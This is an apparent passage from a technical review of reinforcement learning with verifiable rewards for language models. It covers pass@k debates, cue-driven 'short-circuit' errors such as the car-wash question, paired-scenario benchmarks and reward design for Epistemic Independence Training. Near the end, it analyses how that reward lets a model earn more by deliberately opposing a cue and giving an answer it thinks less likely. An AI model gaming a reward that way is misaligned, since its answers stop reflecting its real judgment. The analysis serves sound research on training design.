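Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being a jump. A model that walks straight forwards has a 73% chance of avoiding a jump if it starts three steps from the end, but only a 0.5% chance if it starts fifty steps away. From three steps away, stepping forwards more often therefore has a noticeable effect on the reward. From fifty, the result is practically a coin toss, and stepping forwards a little more often makes almost no difference to it.

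These theorems describe a very simple model, a single-layer linear transformer without the softmax that ordinary transformers use to normalise their attention weights. Training changes only the attention matrix, and the model treats all points symmetrically when training begins. It can write only points, and never the same one twice in a row. Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed most of these assumptions in small experiments and got similar results. With chains of 12 points, the trained model gave the right answer 99.3% of the time and followed the arrows directly in 94.2% of cases. A model trained only on starting points within four steps of the end solved every test example, including those 11 steps away.

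The theorem assumes that the model begins with a slight preference for stepping forwards over stepping backwards, which training then amplifies. This assumption matters more for short-circuit errors, because a model with such an error may begin with a strong preference for the wrong path, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary small language model, on arithmetic puzzles in which equations define variables in terms of one another. On test puzzles of difficulty 15, the model scored 52.9% after training only on that difficulty, 96.2% after training on an even mix of difficulties 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mix of 1 to 10, which left out the test difficulty. They call the first result a complete failure, which seems too strong, but the training loss had levelled off, so more of the same training probably wouldn't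 have helped. Because the mixed data was also more varied, they ran a comparison with equal numbers of difficulty levels and equal shares of the hardest one. Easy puzzles still improved accuracy substantially, though training on very easy puzzles alone failed.

Difficulty here means the number of reasoning steps, and the altered surgeon riddle takes only one. The nearest equivalent of an easy example would be a question with a weaker cue, such as one that puts the same facts in an unfamiliar story. Malek and colleagues found that models answer that kind of question better. But weak cues are only analogous to easy examples, and neither theorem shows that training on them would correct errors on questions with strong cues.

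### The dispute over new abilities

Ran-Milo and colleagues assume that the model starts with some competence. Researchers dispute whether RLVR can ever give a model an ability it lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the best-known negative answer in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For one problem with success rate $p$, it is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as the sampling limit. In practice, researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes one of them:

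$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 points, but pass@256 rises only from 99.4% to 100%. A large gain in pass@256 would mean the model now solves problems it practically never solved before.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but the original models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The original models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256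 fell. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 helped a little, but the original model still solved more problems at large $k$.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing reasoning more frequent but adds no new reasoning. As further evidence, they showed that the original model already gave the trained model's solutions high probability, although they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, raised pass@k at every k.

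Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, measured success on each problem separately and reached a similar result with Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. GRPO helped most where the model already succeeded fairly often. On training problems with a success rate of about 40%, the rate rose by 45 percentage points. On test problems, the largest gain was about 35 points, at a starting rate of about 60%. GRPO made only two previously unsolved training problems solvable, and no test problems, a limit they call the "coverage wall".

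They also found that a small model's chance of solving one problem depended heavily on whether it happened to write "unit" or "block", although the choice made no difference to the mathematics. This is very like a short circuit. After GRPO, the models made fewer elementary mistakes and basic logical errors, but about as many errors in high-school mathematics as before.

To find out what the wall depends on, Qin and colleagues built a toy task with a misleading cue. The cue usually matched the right action in the model's early training data, but not in the data for reinforcement learning. GRPO only slightly expanded the set of problems the model could solve. The expansion was larger when they removed the cue, and also much larger with four times as much reinforcement learning data. So at least in this toy setting, a misleading cue is part of what makes the wall hard to pass.

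#### Counting correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Their best evidence is from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random from that range, with 1,024 attempts at each problem, would get 64% of the problems right at least once. A high pass@k on AIME therefore doesn't show that the original model can reason its way to the answers.

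Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If $D$ of $G$ sampled rollouts meet both conditions, the score for a problem is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Another language model judged the reasoning in each rollout several times. Wen and colleagues reproduced Yue's result on ordinary pass@k, with the original 32-billion-parameter model catching up to the trained one. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The original model largely caught up even on this measure on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on a third, which has many physics questions. Training did improve ordinary pass@k on most versions of a programming benchmark, where guessing is much harder because the program has to run correctly.

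Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some reasoning by hand. They could assess six hard AIME problems that the original model had solved, and for five of them they found at least one solution with correct reasoning. Six problems are too few to settle the matter, and Wen's much larger check relies on a small judge model that can make mistakes. But the objection clearly matters for short-circuit errors, because many altered riddles have only two or three plausible answers. Pass@k would reach nearly 100% on those even if the model never used the decisive fact.

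Wen's theorem can't settle the dispute either, because it assumes that each group contains both right and wrong answers. It explains how training improves reasoning the model already produces, but it doesn't apply to a question the model always gets wrong.

### Results from 2026

Several results from 2026 suggest that the fall in pass@k has more to do with how standard training allocates its updates than with a fixed limit on RLVR. Chen and colleagues point out that once a problem has one correct rollout in eight, its estimated pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on it can't improve that figure but can still make the model's answers less varied. In their 20-pass run, the last 15 passes raised average accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

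They also tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Chance would account for some of these changes, since a model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem has a 46% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

Chen and colleagues' intervention is better evidence. They trained a model only on problems where all eight of its sampled answers were wrong, and its pass@256 rose above the original model's on two hard benchmarks. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which would have left no training signal on these problems. Chen and colleagues skipped that subtraction and gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, so training made all eight answers less likely. On the surgeon riddle, this method could make "mother"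 less likely even if the model never gave any other answer. But it wouldn't control which answer became more likely instead, which could be the stated father or another invented solution, such as a second father.

Standard training can also destroy a rare correct path. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) examines problems that a 7-billion-parameter model originally solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. After GRPO, pass@256 on these problems fell by 39 points, although accuracy on the whole test set rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. The proposed explanation is that most groups on such problems contain no correct rollout, while training on other questions keeps changing the model and making its output less varied, so the rare path can disappear before GRPO ever rewards it.

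To test this, Zhou had the original model try each problem eight times. On problems it failed every time, training only kept the model close to its original behaviour. The 39-point loss disappeared, and overall accuracy rose to 29.0%. The explanation is plausible but not established, because this is a workshop paper on one model and Zhou didn't follow individual paths through training. Problems that the original model almost never solved stayed unsolved under both methods.

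Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got further with limited help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at the edge of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on the teacher's worked solutions, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. Of the 538 problems that the original models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, while 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were.

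The average change from ordinary RLVR was small, but individual results varied widely. On AIME 2025, it raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the version with the teacher did. On another mathematics benchmark, it lowered a Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers one possible reason for this variation. It found that reinforcement learning mostly raised single-attempt accuracy when the model had already studied solutions to the same questions, but also raised pass@32 when training started directly from a pretraining checkpoint.

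Other 2026 results support the older view. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, describes a run on Qwen3-14B in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing which outputs a model tends to produce, without changing how it represents reasoning errors internally.

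Yue's conclusion is too strong as a general law, but it describes fairly well what standard training with small groups tends to do. The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so it could in principle have produced even a "new" solution before training. The practical question is whether the model will find that solution in the number of rollouts developers can run. The models in the studies by Yue, Wen, Qin, Chen, Zhou and Cai have at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models with longer training may behave differently.

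### Errors the model sometimes avoids

Even the pessimistic view is fairly encouraging for short-circuit errors. A model that gets the altered surgeon riddle wrong can already read "the boy's father". It needs to use that ability more reliably, which both sides agree RLVR can achieve.

An error that the model avoids in, say, 30% of rollouts is a good target because nearly every group contains both right and wrong answers, and because Qin's largest gains came at middling success rates like this one. Current models may make many errors of this kind, since the best models in Kelly and colleagues' tests were inconsistent more often than they were always wrong.

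An error that the model avoids once in a thousand rollouts is a different target for training from one it avoids more often, but a short test may not distinguish them. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 256 failures in a row, that limit falls to 1.2%. Developers therefore need many samples before training to know which kind of error they have. They also need to check the reasoning in the successful samples, because a lucky guess doesn't give training any correct reasoning to strengthen.

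If correct paths are very rare, larger groups are more likely to include one, but they soon take a lot of compute. A 50% chance of at least one correct rollout takes 69 rollouts at a success rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. It may take less compute to make success more common first, by adding questions with a weaker cue or a few worked solutions, as Cai and colleagues did. With worked solutions, though, the model learns the correct path by imitation, and reinforcement learning only makes the model follow it more reliably.

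## How to tell a repair from a patch

A model that correctly answers a question it used to get wrong may have been repaired or only patched. In a repair, the model learns to use the decisive fact, on new questions as well as on the trained ones. A patch improves its answers only to the probes, the questions researchers use to test for the error, while the cue still determines its answers elsewhere. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the model's answers to the probes alone.

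The best-known probe of 2026 began as a Mastodon post in February. A user who wanted to wash a car asked four chatbots, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) recounts that all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models. On a single try, 42 answered "walk". In a second round, with ten tries per model, only five answered "drive" every time. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% said "drive".

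The cue here is the short distance, but the decisive fact is that the car has to make the trip because it needs washing. The question only implies this fact, whereas the altered surgeon riddle states outright that the surgeon is the father.

Sonar, from the search company Perplexity, was one of the 11 models that passed on the first try. It chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. That argument had nothing to do with where the car was, and in the ten later runs Sonar repeated it but concluded "walk" every time.

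The question has also become too famous to be a good test. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky explains that models no longer get it wrong because "It's been learned". Opper, the company that ran the 53-model test, has a page called *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, where four newer models had answered the question by the end of July. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all said "drive" and explained that the car must be at the car wash. Claude Fable 5 added that this was "a classic trick question". The explanations are correct, but a model can learn a famous question's explanation along with its answer.

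It's hard to tell from outside whether a model has been repaired or patched. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks describes how a version of DeepSeek R1 worked out the right answer in April, but then decided the question was a riddle and switched to "walk". In May, after an update, it still took the question for a riddle but kept the right answer. chorrocks couldn't tell whether the developer had trained on the test or the improvement had some unrelated cause.

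### Removing the decisive fact

A small change to the errand shows the difference. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car there, so over a short distance the sensible answer is "walk". A model that answered "drive" because the car had to be there should now change its answer, while one that has only learned to say "drive" will repeat it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, turn this comparison into a measurement. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model chooses the action the fact requires (driving) when the fact is present, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses the same action when the fact has gone. The model's selectivity is

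$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always follows the fact has a selectivity of 1, and a model that ignores it has a selectivity of 0. Li and colleagues also put this on the scale of an ordinary accuracy score, as selective balanced accuracy (SBA), which is the average accuracy on the two versions:

$$\text{SBA} = \frac{p_A + (1-p_R)}{2} = \frac{1+S}{2}$$

There are two ways to lose points. Under-activation (UA) means missing the fact when it applies, and its rate is $1-p_A$. Over-activation (OA) means acting on the fact when it doesn't apply, and its rate is $p_R$. An ordinary test has only questions where the fact applies, so it measures $p_A$. Subtracting the paired score from it gives

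$$p_A - \text{SBA} = \frac{p_A + p_R - 1}{2} = \frac{\text{OA} - \text{UA}}{2}$$

An ordinary test therefore flatters a model when over-activation is the more common error, and is too harsh when under-activation is.

A model that always says "drive" has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$. It scores 1 on the ordinary test, but its selectivity is 0 and its SBA is 0.5, the same SBA as a coin toss.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a real and much milder case. On the paired scenarios that Li and colleagues built, it had $p_A = 1.00$ and $p_R = 0.18$, which gives a selectivity of 0.82 and an SBA of 0.91. It never missed a fact that applied, but it still acted on the fact in nearly a fifth of its answers to the version where the fact had been removed. An ordinary test would have given it a perfect score, 0.09 higher than its SBA.

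### Varying the distance

Before building those scenarios, Li and colleagues measured how far the cue itself determines the answer. They used seven open models, because researchers can read the probabilities that such models assign to each possible next word. After the question they appended "Final:" and computed

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At +2.2, for example, "walk" is about nine times as probable. When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models had average scores between +2.2 and +13.8.

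The next test varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in 14 steps, and did the same for a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if it is near and drive if it is far. If a model treated the presence of the car as a strict requirement, distance would not affect its answer, and its car-wash curve would be flat and below zero. If distance mainly determines the answer and the errand is only one more influence, the car-wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee-shop curve, but lower.

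All seven models showed the second pattern. The two curves had a correlation of at least 0.80 in every model, and the same was true for trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop. Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, scored +6.1 for coffee 10 metres away and +2.4 for a car wash at the same distance. The errand pushed it towards driving, but it still preferred walking. It first preferred driving at 1 km for the car wash and at 3 km for coffee. GPT-OSS-20B still preferred to walk to a car wash 2 km away.

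GPT-OSS-120B was the exception on the original question, preferring "drive" in all six wordings. But its car-wash curve also sloped downwards with distance. Its initial preference for walking was weak, only +0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away, so an average shift of −2.5 kept it on the correct "drive" side at every distance. Li and colleagues see this as the same kind of decision as the other models', with a different balance.

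That judgement seems a little too severe for GPT-OSS-120B. A model that fully accounted for the errand's purpose might still favour driving more strongly at 5 km than at 50 metres, because a long distance is a second reason to drive. Its curve can slope with distance and still give the right answer at every point, as GPT-OSS-120B's did. When Li and colleagues varied the price at an unsuitable shop, or the distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase, the paired curves again had similar shapes, yet most of the models chose correctly throughout. The measurement also requires an immediate answer, so it can't show what a model would choose after a chain of thought. The evidence is much stronger for the six models that failed, where the decisive fact clearly had an effect but a short distance outweighed it.

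### From HOB to CORE-100

The car wash is only one question, so Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), 500 prompts about everyday decisions, to find out how common such errors are. The misleading cues are nearness, speed, low price and a suitable-sounding name, such as a gas station for a tyre repair. The facts that should override them fall into five families. The car wash question belongs to the "presence" family, in which an object has to be at the destination. In other families, the chosen method can't do the job (carrying a sofa on foot), or the shop is closed.

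On the 142 basic questions where the fact applies, 14 models averaged 84.2% accuracy. They averaged only 61.5% on presence facts, against 82% to 93% on the other families of facts. Li and colleagues also wrote versions of 19 scenarios with cues of different strengths, and accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. This supports using weaker cues to give reinforcement learning more correct rollouts to reward.

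HOB also contains 141 rewrites with the decisive fact removed, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on these than on the basic questions. But the rewrites also changed other details, so a model could do worse on them for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. In one pair, the original is about someone who needs a clean car before a road trip, while the rewrite is about someone collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. Across all pairs, the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average. When Li and colleagues audited 100 pairs, only four met their later standard for a minimal edit.

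CORE-100 fixes this with 100 scenarios in which a very small edit reverses the right answer. In one, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. Li and colleagues began with 141 candidates, drafted with help from Claude, and had five people judge every version. No one saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round of judging. At least four of the five had to agree on the better action. Two auditors also compared the versions side by side and had to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. One scenario was rejected because it depended on jewellery stores not replacing watch batteries, which many do. They finalized each batch of scenarios before running any model on it.

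The resulting scenarios are well controlled but slightly stilted. Li and colleagues originally planned to require an average naturalness rating of at least 4 out of 5, but they lowered the threshold to 3 because no scenario that met the other criteria would have passed.

Every scenario has two more versions. One states the fact openly ("the couch is far too heavy to carry"), and the other adds an irrelevant clause of the same form about the couch's grey cover. Comparing them separates the effect of the information from the effect of writing more about the couch.

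### Ten models on the paired scenarios

Ten models answered each prompt seven times, choosing between two labelled options. A simple program read the choices, so no language model had to grade them.

| Model | $p_A$ (fact present) | $p_R$ (fact removed) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
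| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Every model over-activated more than it under-activated, so the ordinary score was too high for all ten, by 0.04 to 0.11. The ranking also changes, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping from first to fourth and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth. But the exact order near the top means little, because the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's selectivity runs from 0.74 to 0.89 and overlaps with those of its neighbours.

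The human figures probably overstate how well people do, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. Even so, the raters chose the fact-driven action in 10% of their judgements of the versions without the fact, since some people will drive when carrying a lamp, for example. A model at 0.12 is therefore doing about as well as we could expect, while GPT-5.4's 0.31 is too high.

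The models also fail to be selective in different ways. Claude Opus 4.6's usual answer was correct on both versions of 81 scenarios. In the other 19, it acted on the fact in both versions, though the fact mattered in only one. GPT-OSS-120B also made that mistake in 19 scenarios, but in another 14 it ignored the fact in both versions. Training on more car-wash questions might help with those 14 and make the 19 worse.

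The original failure hasn't disappeared. $p_A$ averaged 0.73 on the 16 presence scenarios and at least 0.92 in every other family, while over-activation was about the same in all families. GPT-5.4 was correct in only 47% of its answers to the presence questions where the fact applied. One question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, and the models said "drive" 46% of the time on average.

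Stating the fact explicitly helped the models that tended to miss it. Compared with the irrelevant clause, it raised accuracy by 0.16 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.12 for GPT-OSS-120B, so these models could evidently use the fact when it was stated.

Li and colleagues tested the models as they stood in July 2026, when several already had successors. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models on 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with unnecessary numbers added that could prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 spotted the problem and declined the task 54.8% of the time, compared with 44.5% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, compared with 41.2% for GPT-5.4. The scores are low partly because the researchers selected tasks that a strong model had failed, so they can't be compared with those in the table.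 They suggest some progress between versions, but the benchmark can't measure selectivity because it doesn't include possible versions of the tasks.

### Fixes and graders under paired scoring

The same ambiguity affects any attempt to correct the error. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt that made it write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. Correct answers to the car-wash question rose from 0 out of 20 to 17 out of 20. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three failures. Telling the model where the car was parked, without asking for these steps, produced only six correct answers. This is good evidence that the early steps of the reasoning matter. But Jo never tested the prompt on a question without the decisive fact, such as one about someone going to the car wash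 to buy a gift card, so the prompt may have made the model say "drive" there too.

A second experiment showed that the improvement was fragile. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tried the same steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the steps alone, the model answered correctly in 100 of 100 trials. When Jo put them inside a real product's instructions, which were more than 60 lines long, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One response opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained why the car had to be there. The product's instructions required the model to lead with specifics, which probably made it commit to an answer too early.

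Li and colleagues tested three prompts of this general kind on CORE-100 with four models: think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, and break the goal into steps. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one of the 12 combinations gave a statistically reliable gain in selectivity. Breaking down the goal with DeepSeek R1 raised it by 0.04. Selectivity fell slightly in six combinations.

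With GPT-5.4, listing the conditions left $p_A$ almost unchanged and raised $p_R$ by 0.05. The prompt would have looked harmless in an ordinary test. A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most important object or place was missing, did much more damage. With DeepSeek R1, $p_A$ barely changed, but $p_R$ rose by 0.31 and selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

Listing the conditions had looked like a real fix on HOB, where it raised GPT-5.4's overall score from 65.8% to 74.8% and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%. (These scores count a prompt as correct only if all ten attempts are correct.) But Llama 4 Scout's whole gain came from questions where the fact didn't apply, and its score on questions where the fact did apply fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4's gain is harder to explain by one-sided scoring, because it improved on both kinds of question. Li and colleagues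 acknowledge that the two benchmarks also differ in format and grading.

Grading was also a serious problem. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses whose correct marks they already knew. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the correct answer and the response. When it was also given a note describing the fact from the original version of each scenario, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without that fact, because it applied a requirement that no longer held.

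This may explain a conflict with another paper by three of the same researchers. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found that four very similar prompts made over-activation far worse in every model tested. That paper used a single language model to grade the answers, but on CORE-100, where a program read the choices, most of the same effects were close to zero. The two papers also used different versions of the scenarios, so the grader may not be the whole explanation.

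A grader with this fault would do more harm in training than in testing. If it supplied the outcome reward, the correct answer to the gift-card question, "walk", would get 0 and "drive" would get 1, so GRPO would teach the model to over-activate. An automatic check avoids this only if each version of a question is stored with its own correct answer.

### Four tests for a claimed repair

Li and colleagues changed the prompts and didn't train any models, so using their method to judge reinforcement learning is an extrapolation. The measurement carries over easily, since selectivity depends only on a model's answers. Their results may not carry over, because prompts barely raised selectivity, while training changes the model itself and could do better or worse. Li, Krishnan and Padman predict that corrections which work on the written reasoning will add over-activation without a repair, but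 they say that reinforcement learning remains untested. Their prediction also rests partly on the doubtful grades.

Some invented numbers show what paired scoring would add:

| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| After a patch | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After a repair | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

On the ordinary test, the patch beats the repair by five points. Its selectivity is lower than before training began.

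A claimed repair should pass four tests, all with questions that the model didn't see in training:

1. Reworded questions. The cue and the decisive fact stay the same, but the wording and the surrounding text change. Jo's prompt would have failed this test as soon as it became part of a longer set of instructions.
2. The decisive fact removed. The edit should be as small as those in CORE-100, and the correct answer should change with it. Developers should report $p_A$ and $p_R$ separately, because selectivity alone doesn't show which error has changed.
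3. Unseen cues. A model trained on short distances should also resist a low price or a claimed majority opinion. Epistemic Independence Training, which aims to make a cue useless for earning reward, needs this test as much as any other method, since a model could learn to ignore one cue and go on following the rest.
4. Ordinary questions. Accuracy should stay the same where no cue misleads, and also where the familiar answer is correct. A model that has learned to answer "father" to the altered surgeon riddle should still answer "mother" to the genuine one.

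No single test is enough. A model trained on matched pairs could pass the second test on errands close to those in its training by memorising that washing means driving and a gift card means walking. The third test would be more likely to expose this. A model could also pass the first three tests but treat every simple question as if it had a hidden catch, which the fourth test is meant to detect.

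Asking a model whether it knows the decisive fact is not a useful way to tell a repair from a patch, because models with the error usually know the fact too. Wu, Xue and colleagues went back to cases where four models had noticed that a task was impossible and helped with it anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the task, the models got it right more than 90% of the time. Li, Krishnan and Padman used simple classifiers to detect, from the internal activations of two open models, whether the decisive fact applied. The classifiers were right in 94.5% of cases for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, but the strength of the internal signal was only weakly related to the answer the model favoured.

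The tests also need enough questions. In the prompting experiments on CORE-100, which used 100 scenarios and seven answers to each version, the margin of error on a change in selectivity was roughly ±0.03 to ±0.07. That is enough to detect a repair like the one in the invented example, but confirming a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 would require a larger set of questions.

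## Training that makes the cue useless for earning reward

Outcome rewards strengthen any habit that leads to right answers, including following a cue that is usually right. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove this incentive by changing the training data. In their method, Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), every question comes with a cue that is right in half the samples and wrong in the rest. A model that always follows the cue is right only half the time, so it has to find another way to earn more reward. The researchers trained models on one kind of cue, a claimed majority opinion, and tested them on three others.

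Ordinary RLVR doesn't seem to weaken the effect of such cues. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared five open models before and after the final reinforcement learning stage of their training. In 12 of 13 comparisons, cues pointing to a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B", had a larger effect after that stage.

### The data and the reward

Wang and colleagues took the questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and reduced each to one right and one wrong option. The training set has 4,637 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and law. After the options, each prompt includes a claim that most people favour one of them, written from one of 24 templates such as "90% of people believe option X is better".

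The validation set has 246 questions in the same four subjects, and the test set has 432 in biology, computer science, economics and health. Besides majority claims, both include three types of cue that the models did not meet in training:

- Authority: a claim that experts or research support an option.
- Distraction: an irrelevant personal detail, for example that someone collects stamps.
- Position: the same two options in the opposite order.

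A cue that is right half the time is useless here only because there are two options. With ten, a blind guess is right 10% of the time, so following the cue would be much better than guessing. The cue would carry no information only if it pointed to an option at random.

The reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{ind}}$$

The format reward is 0.1 if the response contains a marked reasoning section and a readable answer. A program checks only that these are present, so the quality of the reasoning doesn't affect the score. The accuracy reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

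The independence reward depends on the cue. Let $y$ be the model's answer, $y^*$ the correct answer and $b$ the option that the cue supports. If the cue is misleading ($b \neq y^*$), then

$$R_{\text{ind}} = \begin{cases} +\gamma_1 & \text{if } y = y^* \\ -\gamma_1 & \text{if } y = b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the cue is right ($b = y^*$), then

$$R_{\text{ind}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y = y^* \\ -\gamma_2 & \text{if } y \neq y^* \end{cases}$$

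Wang and colleagues set $\gamma_1 = 0.5$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.3$. Leaving out the format reward, the totals are:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Right cue | 1.0 | −0.3 |

A right answer earns no bonus when the cue is also right, because such a bonus could teach the model to follow cues. With these reward values, Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the best policy must ignore the cue entirely isn't quite true.

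### An incentive to oppose the cue

Suppose a model would answer a fraction $a$ of the questions correctly on its own. It could ignore the cue, always follow it, or always choose the other option. The expected rewards are

$$\text{ignore: } a + \frac{(2a-1)\gamma_1 - (1-a)\gamma_2}{2}$$

$$\text{follow: } \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma_1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{oppose: } \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2}{2}$$

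With the published values, ignoring the cue earns $1.65a - 0.4$, following it earns 0.25, and opposing it earns 0.60.

| Accuracy without the cue | Ignore | Follow | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 60.6% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 66.2% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 1.09 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Opposing the cue earns more reward than ignoring it whenever the model's accuracy without a cue is below about 61%. Qwen3-4B, the main model in the experiments, answered 66.2% of the validation questions correctly without a cue, so ignoring the cue was slightly better for this model.

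That average covers easy and hard questions. When the model can only guess, it earns more on average by choosing against the majority, since a right answer then earns 1.5 and a wrong one loses only 0.3. The highest-earning policy is to work out the answer and choose the majority's option only when at least 61% sure of it. A model that is 55% sure the majority is right would therefore earn more, on average, by giving the answer it thinks less likely.

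So the robustness bonus leaves an incentive to oppose the cue. Setting $\gamma_2$ to twice $\gamma_1$ would remove it by moving the break-even point to 50%. Dropping both terms would also remove it, because on balanced data with the accuracy reward alone, ignoring the cue earns $a$, while following or opposing it earns 0.5.

The experiments suggest why Wang and colleagues kept the independence reward. Their robustness rate measures how often a model's answer stays the same when a cue is added. Under misleading majority claims, it was 63.6% for the untrained Qwen3-4B and 80.0% after EIT, but only 65.8% without the independence reward. With the accuracy reward alone, the results were indistinguishable from the untrained model's. Balanced data may therefore make a cue useless without giving the model enough incentive to stop using it. At 66.2% accuracy, ignoring the cue earns an average of 0.16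 more reward than following it under the accuracy reward, and 0.44 more under the full reward.

The bonus's effect also depends on whether GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the standard version does. All the rollouts in a group answer the same prompt, so if they all have the right format, they can receive only two different rewards. With the division, rewards of 1.5 and −0.5 would give the same advantages as 1 and 0. The formula in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* leaves out the division, so the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers matters. That gap is 2.0 when the cue is misleading and 1.3 when it is right, which makes the advantages about one and a half times as large for misleading cues, given the same share of right answers.

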